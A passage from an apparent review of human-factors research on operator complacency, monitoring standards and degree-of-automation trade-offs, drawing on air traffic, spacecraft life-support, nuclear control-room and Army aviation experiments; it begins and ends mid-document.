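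The scores predict behavior too weakly to be used for choosing or rejecting individual supervisors. Suppose that the correlation of −0.38 held for real monitoring as well as for stated intentions, and that an employer flagged the half of the staff with the highest scores. If both measures followed a normal distribution, about 38 of every 100 flagged people would belong to the more watchful half of the staff, compared with 50 if the employer chose people at random. Job applicants could also easily guess that an employer wants them to disagree with a statement that monitoring is a waste of time.

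A high score also can't show that someone was complacent on a particular occasion, such as before an accident. To show that, an investigator needs evidence of what the person checked and a standard for how often they should have checked it.

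## Air traffic controllers' eye movements and how much monitoring is enough

An eye tracker can supply much of the evidence about what a person checked. It uses a camera, mounted on the screen or on a pair of glasses, to work out where someone is looking from the position of the pupils. The eyes rest on one spot, usually for a few tenths of a second, then jump to another, and researchers call each rest a fixation. They divide the screen into areas, such as a radar picture and the panel where an automated aid shows its messages, and record when the eyes enter and leave each area.

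Researchers can use such a recording to count the looks at a display, which shows how much attention it gets overall, or to measure the gaps between looks. Only the gaps show how long a failure could go unnoticed, because two supervisors with the same count can space their looks differently. Suppose that each looks at a set of gauges 60 times in ten minutes. One looks every ten seconds, while the other looks every five seconds for five minutes and then ignores the gauges for five minutes. If both carry on like this and a failure occurs at a random moment, the first supervisor will next look at the gauges about 5 seconds later on average, and the second about 76 seconds later.

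Establishing a standard for how often someone should look is harder, and most of the dispute over complacency since 2000 has been about that standard.

### Controllers who missed a conflict

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a proposal under which pilots would choose their own heading, height and speed and be mainly responsible for keeping clear of other aircraft. Controllers would need automated aids to keep supervising such traffic, so the researchers gave the participants one that predicted conflicts between aircraft.

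In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second experiment the aid missed one conflict, and the controllers, despite their professional experience, were less likely to detect that conflict with the aid than when they worked by hand. In the 1989 experiment on a similar task, by contrast, students with an aid detected almost as many of the conflicts it missed as students without one.

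The researchers also recorded eye movements. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less. A controller can miss a conflict by looking at the two aircraft without seeing that their paths will cross, or by looking at them too little to have a chance of noticing. The eye movements point to the second cause, which the attention account of complacency predicts.

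The evidence is still limited. Each controller had only one such conflict to catch, so the researchers could see who caught it but could not estimate how often a given controller would miss one. The link also does not show that looking less caused the miss. A controller who found the simulation tiring might have looked less and also thought less about what was on the screen.

### Looking without noticing

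Complacency is not only a matter of where people look. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman had already moved the gauges in the flight simulation to the centre of the screen, but complacency persisted. In 1997, Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking task itself, so that anyone steering had them in view, but people still missed failures of the automation.

The same thing happens to a driver who looks straight at the car ahead while planning dinner and brakes late when its brake lights come on. An eye tracker would record perfect monitoring because the driver's eyes were in the right place, even though their attention was elsewhere.

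Eye tracking can also miss monitoring that took place, because people see movement and flashing lights at the edge of their vision. A supervisor may notice an alarm light without looking directly at it. How serious this error is depends on the display. A controller can't read an aircraft's height from the corner of an eye, so one who never looks at the figures can't be checking them. Few looks are therefore good evidence of little monitoring when the display has small print. Many looks are much weaker evidence of good monitoring, because the eye tracker can't show whether the person took anything in.

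Researchers can partly tell whether people register what they look at by checking whether they respond to it. If a person looks at a pointer that has moved out of its normal range and does nothing, they probably didn't register what it showed. But this check only works when something has failed, and failures are rare in studies of reliable automation.

### A perfect monitor also misses failures

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to inferring complacency from missed failures. A person with several tasks can look at only one thing at a time, so the best strategy is to look more often at displays that change often or where an error would be serious. Even someone who monitors perfectly will miss some failures, or notice them late, because they occur while that person is rightly looking somewhere else. To show complacency, a researcher must work out how often a perfect observer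 would look and show that the person looked less often.

On this view, people can also monitor too much. Someone who looks at the automation more often than is optimal is too sceptical of it and neglects other work. Moray calls monitoring at about the right rate "eutactic".

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much the optimum can vary. Suppose that a supervisor looks at an automated display every T minutes and that each look costs c, because it takes time from other work. Failures arrive at random at a rate of r per minute, and each minute of delay in noticing one costs k. A failure waits half an interval on average, so the total cost per minute is:

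c/T + rkT/2

The first part falls as the interval gets longer and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/(rk))

If a minute's delay in noticing a failure is as bad as ten looks, and there are 0.02 failures per minute (one every 50 minutes), the best interval between looks is √(2/(0.02 × 10)), or about 3.2 minutes. If failures are a hundred times rarer, the best interval is about 32 minutes.

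| | One failure every 50 minutes | One failure every 83 hours | One failure every 83 hours, with delay 100 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best interval between looks | 3.2 minutes | 32 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Average delay in noticing a failure | 1.6 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Failures noticed within five minutes | 100% | 16% | 100% |

Suppose a researcher tests the supervisor in the middle column and counts a failure as missed if the supervisor hasn't noticed it within five minutes. By this measure, the supervisor will miss 84 percent of the failures even while monitoring perfectly. The researcher might well call this complacency, especially after seeing how rarely the supervisor looked at the display.

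But the last column shows that a low failure rate alone doesn't always justify checking less often. The best interval between checks depends on the failure rate multiplied by the harm caused by delay, so a rare but very damaging failure may need to be checked for as often as a common, minor one.

The model also shows how hard it is to fault someone for a small lapse in monitoring. Looking half or twice as often as is optimal raises the total cost by only 25 percent. If the best interval is 3.2 minutes, someone who looks every six minutes does little harm. A supervisor also rarely knows the failure rate or the cost of delay precisely. If the failure rate is actually four times what the supervisor believes, the interval should be half as long.

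Moray and Inagaki's objection applies to the 1993 experiment, but it doesn't account for the difference between the groups. Constant and alternating automation failed at similar rates, so they should have needed similar monitoring, yet the people with constant automation caught far fewer failures. At least one group's monitoring must have been some way from optimal. Detection rates alone can't show whether the people with constant automation looked too little or those with alternating automation were so wary that they looked too much.

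### Comparing people's looks with a computed optimum

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to determine how much monitoring is enough by calculating the optimum. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. They could then calculate how much worse a person's actual pattern of looks was than the best one. They applied the model to data from an earlier experiment.

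The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The square-root formula, in which the best interval between checks grows as failures become rarer, gives a different result because it assumes that a failure stays in place and does steadily more harm until someone notices it. In the 1993 version of the flight simulation, a malfunction that the automation missed disappeared after ten seconds. Such a time limit is enough to make the best strategy independent of reliability over a wide range.

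If a failure can be detected only within ten seconds of its start, a single look reveals only failures that began in the previous ten seconds. If the automation misses two malfunctions in ten minutes, the chance that one began in that period is about 1 in 30. If it misses seven, the chance is about 1 in 9. If catching a failure is worth the effort of 50 looks, each look is worthwhile in both cases, as long as it comes at least ten seconds after the last one. The best strategy is then to look every ten seconds, because longer gaps would let failures through and shorter gaps would show the same ones twice. Reliability would matter only if catching a failure were worth fewer than 30 looks, in which case a supervisor with the more reliable automation should stop looking altogether.

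The people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than those with variable automation, which suggests that they were further from the optimum. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with blaming complacency for the group's poor performance. If people check less because the automation has been reliable, their monitoring should get worse the longer it stays reliable. The improvement may have come from learning how to manage several tasks at once.

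That is a reasonable argument that complacency doesn't build up during a session, but a less convincing one that the people weren't complacent at all. By the definition used in this field, someone who checks too little throughout a session has been complacent the whole time, even if they get slightly closer to checking enough by the end. The calculation also relies on weights that the researchers chose, and the participants may have valued the tasks differently.

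### Counting the checks that a diagnosis needs

Another way to set a standard is to choose a task that itself determines which checks are necessary. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology did this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system that automatically controls the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure. Occasionally a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and lists what to do, and the person orders the repair.

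Each fault has its own symptoms, so the researchers could list the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis. In a later version of the simulation, the simplest faults needed two readings and harder ones three or four. The score is the share of the needed readings that the person looked at before ordering the repair. If a diagnosis needs four readings and someone opens three of them, the score is 75 percent, and opening irrelevant readings doesn't raise it.

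This simulation also needs no eye tracker, because it hides the readings until the person clicks on them, then shows them for ten seconds, and the computer records each click. Clicking is more deliberate than glancing, so a click is better evidence that the person wanted the information. But clicking also takes more effort. In the square-root model, a look that takes four times as much effort doubles the best interval between looks, so people may check less often in this simulation than in a control room with everything on display.

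Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the procedure. The students first learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session, so they knew how to check the diagnostic aid. On another day they learned to use the aid, with explicit warnings that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. They then worked with it for 100 minutes while writing down one reading every minute and clicking on a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times.

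Fourteen faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, so the researchers could record how people checked while it was working properly. It failed to report the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

On average, people made only 60 percent of the needed checks on the aid's first nine diagnoses, which were correct. At the last fault, the aid's diagnosis was wrong, and 74 percent of people ordered the wrong repair. Those who caught the error had made 89 percent of the needed checks on the earlier faults, compared with 49 percent for those who accepted the diagnosis. None of the complacency questionnaires has shown such a clear connection with behaviour.

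This answers much of Moray and Inagaki's objection, because the researchers had a standard, had told the participants to check, and measured the shortfall before anything went wrong instead of inferring it from the error. The standard lists the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether verifying every diagnosis was the best use of the students' time when they had two other tasks and the aid had been right all nine times. Checking less may have been a reasonable choice, but that is a weak defence of the students who had been told to cross-check and skipped half the checks, because following the instructions was part of their job.

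### What experience of failures teaches

Bahner and colleagues also tested whether trainees check the aid more carefully after seeing it fail. During training, half of the students had an aid that failed to report two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they learned of both. The other half had an aid that reported all ten faults, and they received only the warning.

In the two minutes before each fault, when the aid was reporting nothing wrong, the students who had seen the failures opened 19.1 readings a minute, compared with 14.4 for those who had only been warned. When the aid first failed to report a fault in the test, 2 of the 11 students who had seen the failures (18 percent) overlooked it, compared with 8 of the 10 who had only been warned (80 percent). The groups were small, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

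At the second unreported fault, the gap had almost closed, at 18 and 22 percent. By then the students who had received only the warning had experienced a failure themselves, and that apparently had the effect on them that the warning had not.

Students who noticed the first unreported fault had not clicked open significantly more readings beforehand than students who overlooked it. With about 20 people, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. A simple count of looks is also limited here because there was no list of needed checks for quiet periods. The 19 readings a minute may include many that would never have revealed the fault.

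Seeing the aid miss faults had no effect on how people treated its diagnoses. Both groups made about the same share of the needed checks, and about the same number in each accepted the wrong diagnosis. In a companion experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, the aid instead gave some trainees wrong diagnoses. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been warned, but they did not monitor more when the aid was silent.

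People therefore seem to learn which errors a particular function makes, rather than becoming suspicious of the whole machine. Earlier work by Muir and Moray had suggested that distrust spreads from one function to another. If the Berlin results hold in general, training has to include every important kind of failure, and someone who has practised with alarms that fail to sound may still accept a false diagnosis.

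It is unclear how long the benefit lasts, because the trainees were tested on the same day they were trained. They had also seen an aid that missed one fault in five. If an employer staged failures at that rate for a machine that really fails once a year, staff would get a false idea of how often it fails. They might then check it too much, or discover the deception and discount the training.

The share of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis also differed, from 21 percent in the companion experiment to 75 percent in the one with unreported faults (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). Each experiment had about two dozen people, and the kinds of training differed, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often operators in general would accept a wrong diagnosis.

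### People who made every check and still accepted the error

The number of checks looks less decisive in the 2012 paper than it did in 2008. In the paper's first experiment, 56 engineering students used a revised version of the life-support simulation. Fourteen diagnosed every fault by hand, and the other 42 had an aid. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then misdiagnosed one.

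These students made 93.5 percent of the needed checks, and this rate did not decline over the two hours. Over that time, they opened fewer of the extra readings that were useful but not strictly necessary. Someone who counted all their looks would have seen monitoring decline and might have mistaken this for complacency. The students did skip slightly more of the needed checks as checking got harder, from about 2 percent for the simplest faults to 9 percent for the most complex.

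Even so, 18 of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who worked by hand, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially difficult. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, whereas in 2008 only about a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had made all the checks.

While the aid was right, the students who would later catch its error spent about as long on each reading as those who would miss it. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down, while the others kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues describe one possible explanation as "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people open the reading because the procedure calls for it but don't take in that it contradicts the aid. People may also see the contradiction but decide that the aid must be right. Both can lead to the same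 wrong repair as incomplete checking, but counting the readings people open detects only incomplete checking.

Someone who notices that a tank level is wrong will look at it for longer, so the slower pace may have been a result of catching the error and doesn't prove that careful reading helped people find it. To tell which came first, a researcher would need to know what people understood at each moment, perhaps by asking them about the readings as SAGAT does.

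The finding resembles Duley's. People had the gauges directly in view in one study and clicked to see the readings in the other, but in both they could look at the evidence of a failure without acting on it. Advice to check more doesn't help a person who makes every check and still accepts the aid's mistake. It might help more to have people write down their own interpretation of the evidence before they see the aid's diagnosis, though this would use up some of the time the aid was supposed to save.

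The figures also bear on how much monitoring is enough, because students who checked a good aid imperfectly made far fewer wrong diagnoses than students who worked carefully without it. Those who worked by hand got about 9 percent of their diagnoses wrong in the same two hours, or roughly 1.7 errors each over the 19 faults. Those with the aid made almost no errors while it was right, and 43 percent of them made one when it was wrong, or a little over 0.4 errors each. That advantage would not hold if the aid's mistakes fell on the faults that do the most damage.

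### Automation that almost never fails

All of these experiments had to include failures often enough to measure something. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the conditions of real work. In that study, 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, and the automation made only two mistakes, a missed target and a false alarm. About a third of the participants noticed the miss, and about two thirds noticed the false alarm.

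The false alarm was probably easier to notice because it draws people's eyes to the place where the machine is wrong. A miss looks the same as a moment when nothing is happening, so only someone who is already looking can catch it. The eye movements fit this explanation, since people who caught the mistakes looked longer at the central feed and returned to it more often than those who did not.

The study shows that most people miss a silent failure of a nearly perfect machine, but Moray and Inagaki's question of how much monitoring is enough still applies. When the machine misses only one target in 40 minutes across three feeds, people have little reason to watch any feed closely unless that target matters a great deal. Without a value for the target, nobody can say whether the two thirds who overlooked it were complacent or had divided their attention well and been unlucky.

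An employer can avoid some of this difficulty by setting the standard in advance, based on the time available to act rather than an estimate of how often the machine fails. Suppose a conflict between two aircraft becomes visible on the radar eight minutes before they would meet, and a controller needs two minutes to turn one of them safely. A controller who scans the whole picture at least every six minutes will then see each conflict in time, whether the aid misses one a day or one a year. A researcher can use an eye tracker to check whether the controller met this standard by measuring the gaps between scans, not just counting looks. The drawback is that the controller has to keep scanning at the same rate even when the aid hardly ever misses a conflict.

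Supervisors who set their own interval between checks can also make it too long because they overlook some failures. Foroughi and colleagues found that trust in the automation fell among people who noticed its mistakes and rose among people who did not. If a failure leaves no trace, people who overlook it count it as a success. Someone who notices only a third of a machine's failures will think it fails a third as often as it does. By the square-root formula, that person will choose an interval about 1.7 times as long as the right one, and will then notice even fewer failures.

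## Whether more automation makes failures worse: a meta-analysis and a nuclear control-room test

How well a supervisor handles a machine's failure may depend on the degree of automation, meaning how much the machine does and how late in the task it acts, as well as on how often the machine fails. Many researchers expect that as the degree of automation rises, routine work will go better and mental workload will fall, but supervisors will know less about what is going on and cope worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

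Even if the trade-off is real, more automation can still be better. Suppose a more automated system saves one extra minute on every job it handles correctly and adds 20 extra minutes to every job where it fails. It still saves time overall if it fails less than once in 21 jobs. To calculate this, a designer needs to know how large both effects are.

### How the meta-analysis ranked 18 experiments

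The main evidence for the trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They collected 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of these reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used rankings.

Suppose an experiment compares manual work, an aid that diagnoses faults, and an aid that both diagnoses and repairs them. Manual work gets rank 0 for degree of automation, and the two aids get ranks 1 and 2. The results get ranks too, but only statistically significant differences count. If people do significantly better with either aid than by hand, and about equally well with both, the two aids tie for first place.

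Onnasch and colleagues then calculated a rank correlation for each experiment and averaged the results. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they have no consistent relationship. In the table, return-to-manual performance covers only complete breakdowns of the automation. The p-value is the chance of getting an average at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if there were no real trend.

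| Measure | Experiments | Trend as predicted | No clear trend | Opposite trend | Average rank correlation | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Mental workload (ratings) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

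Onnasch and colleagues considered the lumberjack effect fairly conclusively confirmed, although they were more cautious about awareness. The benefit to routine performance is clear, but the other three results are weaker than they look. The p-value for workload appears to be a mistake, because the 12 published correlations give about 0.11. The meta-analysis also tested for a trend in only one direction, although more automation might well improve awareness. Testing in both directions would give p-values of about 0.06 for return-to-manual performance, 0.10 for awareness and 0.23 for workload.

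The ranking method can also make the degree of automation seem more important than it is. In the example with two aids, the rank correlation with performance is 0.82, even though the second aid was no better than the first. A high correlation may show only that some automation is better than none. On the other hand, small experiments often miss real differences, and the method treats every missed difference as a tie. A designer also can't tell from the correlations how large the differences are in minutes or errors.

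### Lost awareness and complacency in one measure

The awareness row combines very different measures. Onnasch and colleagues included answers to SAGAT questions and ratings from the SART questionnaire. They also counted errors of omission, where people failed to respond because the automation had not alerted them, and errors of commission, where people followed its wrong advice. They reasoned that someone who makes such an error has not realised the automation is wrong.

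These are the same errors that other researchers use as evidence of complacency or automation bias. A supervisor may miss a failure because they checked too little or because they checked but misunderstood the display, and the meta-analysis would count both as lost awareness. It has no separate measure of complacency, so it can't show whether people check less as the degree of automation rises.

The two kinds of failure were also in different rows. If an aid stopped working and people had to take over, their results counted as return-to-manual performance. If the aid kept working but gave wrong advice, their errors counted as lost awareness. The first case mainly tests skill and readiness to take over, while in the second people first have to notice that something is wrong.

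### The step from analysing to choosing

Onnasch and colleagues also proposed that the harm is greatest when automation goes from analysing information to choosing what to do. For example, an aid might go from reporting that a pump is leaking to telling the operator to close a valve. They reasoned that people remember and understand more when they come up with an action themselves. They recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if taking over by hand is a serious concern.

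Six of the 18 experiments compared automation on both sides of the boundary. In these, the degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with return-to-manual performance. The second figure comes from only two of the six, both by Manzey's group in Berlin, because the others did not measure return-to-manual performance. Those two also account for much of the overall return-to-manual result. The average for the other seven experiments that measured it is −0.17, which is not statistically significant.

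The boundary is therefore a reasonable hypothesis. It fits the navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris, who thought passive processing explained the slow decisions after a failure. But showing that crossing the boundary matters more than any other increase in automation would take several more experiments, preferably by other groups.

The meta-analysis also found no sign that expertise, the number of tasks or the type of display changed the trade-off. This doesn't conflict much with the 1993 finding that people become complacent when they have other tasks, because only four of the 18 experiments had a single task and they didn't measure complacency.

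### An experiment that doesn't fit

One of the 18 was Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Thirty people did a simulated control task in which people or the computer could do each of four jobs: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The automation failed several times.

People benefited most from automation that carried out actions, but only while it worked. They recovered worse from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. This supports the trade-off. When the computer selected the option, however, people had lower workload and better awareness, whereas the proposed boundary predicts worse awareness. Perhaps they had more time to look at the situation when they didn't have to decide. Overall performance was only slightly better.

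Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This finding is hard to place on any scale of more and less automation.

In the meta-analysis, the experiment has a correlation of 0.60 between the degree of automation and awareness, so more automation went with better awareness. The correlation with workload is 0.80, meaning that workload also rose, although Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when decisions were automated. Both can be true, because a trend over all the levels can differ from the effect of automating one function. But if the positive sign on the workload correlation is a mistake, the corrected average for workload across the meta-analysis would be −0.38, with a p-value of about 0.02. Whether the meta-analysis shows a clear reduction in workload therefore depends on this one experiment.

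### From students to plant operators

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning argued that such results can't be applied to complex workplaces. They accepted that the meta-analysis might predict what happens in simple work that students can learn in a few hours. Jamieson is an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Skraaning works at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, which runs a simulated nuclear control room in Halden.

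The meta-analysis looked separately at the four experiments with other participants and found little sign of the trade-off. Two are weak tests, because one gave military personnel a task outside their expertise and the other used a futuristic task that only partly matched its participants' experience. The third is Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers, which the meta-analysis scored as zero on every measure. That score is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that the aid had both a benefit and a drawback.

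The fourth, by Sarter and Schroeder, tested airline pilots in a full simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning's table shows that automation improved the pilots' routine performance but has no entry for failures. Yet Onnasch and colleagues had cited this experiment as an example of the trade-off, with better routine performance and worse performance when the automation failed. The evidence from professionals is therefore limited, but less one-sided than the table suggests.

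Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that anyone can rank the automation of a real plant. Their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes a 1998 experiment in which experts had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce this classification from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. They could produce almost any classification, depending on whether they counted actions or added up durations and on which devices they included, but none matched the experts'.

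Several airlines had a similar problem, according to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that Jamieson and Skraaning cite. Their early policies ranked cockpit automation in fixed levels, but they gave this up because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in ways that don't form a single scale. This makes it very hard to apply the trade-off to a whole cockpit or plant. The problem matters less for a single aid that comes in several versions, which is what most experiments compare.

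### The control-room experiment

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off using data from licensed nuclear operators in a 2002 Halden experiment originally run for a different purpose. Crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, ran realistic test procedures on the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant. They worked by hand and with three increasing degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. In some situations a valve failed to close, and the crew had to deal with it.

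The researchers measured crews' workload, their awareness and how well they handled the valve failure. To measure awareness, they used a questionnaire on how important different plant readings were in the current situation. Operators also rated how much difficulty they had carrying out the procedures, which the researchers took as a sign of being out of the loop.

The degree of automation did not significantly affect crews' workload or how they handled the failure. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the predicted effect. However, operators reported more difficulty when the automation did more, which fits the trade-off.

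Jamieson and Skraaning called the effect on awareness large, with an effect size of 0.30. An effect size of this kind is roughly the share of the variation in scores associated with the degree of automation, once other known differences are set aside. But the 0.30 comes from a test for a straight-line trend. The overall comparison of the four conditions implies about 0.11, with a p-value of 0.05. On the same basis, the effect on the operators' ratings of difficulty was 0.20. The difficulty result, which supports the trade-off, was therefore stronger than the awareness result, which contradicts it, although they measure different things.

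An earlier experiment with a similar procedure system, at a simulator run by the French electricity company EDF, found that routine work was more efficient with more automation, but found no effect on failures, awareness or workload. Most of its participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and didn't have to use the system. The published statistics imply that there were only about six participants, so the failure to find an effect means very little.

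### Objections to the experiment

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who conducted the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the control-room experiment had not tested their claim. Their main objection was that a valve had failed while the procedure system kept working. The trade-off concerns what happens when the support system itself disappears or makes a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong step. More help from a working system might well make a valve failure easier to handle.

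This objection is convincing. An earlier table by Jamieson and Skraaning listed the crews' task performance as routine and left the failure column empty. By 2020 they had reclassified it as failure performance and said the experiment had no measure of routine performance. Without one, they could not compare how much automation helps in normal operation with how much it hurts in a failure, which is another of the objections.

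Wickens and colleagues also criticised the awareness questionnaire because it covered only which information was important. An operator may know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. SAGAT would have tested knowledge of the actual state. Wickens and colleagues added that the answers might partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. This explains the result less convincingly, because the same crews worked in all four conditions and their general knowledge should have been much the same in each. However, the automation could have shown them which readings mattered without helping them keep track of the values.

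The experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference in performance. Wickens and colleagues noted that each condition had only eight crews and that the article gave no calculation of statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. If researchers test the same eight crews in two conditions, they have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference between conditions is more than one standard deviation of the individual crews' differences. To detect an average difference of half a standard deviation with the same reliability, they would need about 34 licensed crews, which few countries could spare for an experiment.

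Wickens and colleagues' last objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted the operators' ratings because performance had not changed. They thought the ratings deserved more weight because these questions came closest to the claim under test, and they asked why researchers would collect such data and then treat it as having little to offer designers. However, people are poor judges of their own awareness, and operators who feel less involved may still perform well. The ratings are evidence that automation made the work feel harder to follow, but they don't show that crews would have handled a failure of the procedure system worse.

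In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections and kept their conclusion. They still warned designers that evidence for the trade-off in complex work is lacking. This warning is justified, since the meta-analysis included almost no experts and its failure results rest heavily on two experiments. Their stronger claim, that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers", goes too far, because an experiment in which the automation never failed can't show that failures are no more harmful at higher degrees of automation.

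Wickens and colleagues drew more cautious conclusions in 2020 than those in the 2014 meta-analysis. They agreed that its lack of professionals in realistic settings was a drawback, and said it was still an open question whether its findings apply to complex workplaces.

### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute over the valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to examine the concept of failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued that confusion about this concept has left researchers unsure which failures are suitable for testing their predictions. They consider a definition limited to faults in the support system too narrow, and one that includes every human misunderstanding of automation too broad.

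Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, after a faulty sensor led its software to push the nose down repeatedly. Skraaning (2024) wrote in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* that the automation worked as its designers intended but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. A definition that covered only broken software or hardware would leave out these accidents.

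Skraaning and Jamieson divide the problems into three groups:

- **Elementary failures** occur in the automation itself, for example when its program contains an error or it loses power.
- **Systemic failures** come from the way automation and the rest of the system affect each other. A sensor may feed it false data, two automatic systems may work against each other, or a controller may hide a leak by compensating for it.
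- **Breakdowns in the interaction** between people and automation include misleading advice and changes of mode that the operator doesn't notice.

They leave out slips by people and organisations, such as poor training.

The broader definition is useful, but it doesn't make the control-room experiment a valid test of automation failure. It would have been a systemic failure if the procedure system had carried on as though the valve had closed. But if the system was simply helping the crew while a valve was stuck, the automation had not failed under either definition. A valid test requires the automation's behaviour to mislead the crew or leave them without help, regardless of which component breaks.

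Several researchers responded to the proposal. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, accepted the idea of systemic failures but wanted to study how a whole system of people and machines responds. She also questioned excluding human slips, because a misleading design or poor training may cause them. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) focuses instead on displays, which should show a crew what the automation is doing both when it fails and when it works as designed. Van Paassen (2024) stressed that workers will still need training for equipment failures when workplaces introduce AI.

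Cooke describes an experiment that shows why the type of failure matters. Teams of three used a simulated drone to photograph targets. One member was supposedly an AI but was really a person following instructions. When part of a display failed, the other two worked around it by passing each other the missing information. When the supposed AI misunderstood them, they kept repeating their request, and many teams moved on to the next target without a photograph. Some participants thought they were at fault because they expected the AI to know the task better than they did.

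Both were machine failures, as far as the participants knew, but one led people to reorganise their work and the other led them to give up. A single score for performance under failure would not show this difference. The trade-off might also be strong for one type of failure and absent for another, which could explain some of the disagreement between experiments.

### New experiments on failures and workload

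Skraaning's group has since begun to study systemic failures directly, in a simulator of a small modular reactor. Operators work alone, and the automation may hide a fault in the plant or keep working toward its set goals without detecting the fault. The researchers want to see how such failures affect operators and what might help them. The automation itself now causes the trouble, which fixes the main weakness of the control-room experiment. To test the trade-off, though, the researchers would also have to vary the degree of automation and measure routine performance.

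Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two levels of automation in a simulated nuclear emergency procedure. Several workload measures differed between the levels by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Workload also tended to be lower than in an earlier study of conventional operations. That supports the idea that automation affects workload in nuclear tasks, where Jamieson and Skraaning had found no effect. However, comparisons between separate studies are less reliable because the participants and tasks may differ.

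The trade-off is also uncertain for people with no training. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, points out that nearly a billion people now use generative AI, but that researchers established the lumberjack effect only with trained operators in limited domains. The term "trained operators" overstates the training behind the 2014 evidence, most of which came from students who had practised an experimental task.

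## Measuring workload and awareness together: Army aviators in 2026

Much of the dispute over the nuclear control-room experiment was about whether one questionnaire had measured awareness. Researchers can guard against this problem by measuring the same thing in several ways and checking whether the results agree. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, taking 27 measures of workload, awareness and trust from 24 qualified Army aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory.

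The aviators had flown about 2,590 hours on average. Each completed four ten-minute sessions on a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, the simple flight simulation from the 1993 complacency experiment. They kept a drifting circle on target, managed fuel, responded to lights and retuned radios when they heard their call sign.

The simulation included adaptive automation, which takes over tasks when a person has too much to do and hands them back when the person has too little. A real system might detect overload from a pilot's heartbeat or eyes, but this is still unreliable. Vogl and colleagues instead used a computer model called IMPRINT, which gave a workload value to each of 192 combinations of tasks. When the value crossed an upper limit, the program automated the task that would lower the workload most. The automation performed about as well as a novice, with a target score of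 80 percent on most tasks.

The researchers varied how the system handed over tasks and which display it used. With voluntary handover, the program changed a switch's colour to suggest automating a task or taking it back, and the aviator decided. With forced handover, the program made the change itself. The transparent display had an extra panel showing the modelled workload and its limits, while the opaque display had only the switches. The panel also let aviators adjust how the program made its decisions, so it gave them more control as well as more information. Every aviator worked with all four combinations, in varying order.

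### How the laboratory measured each state

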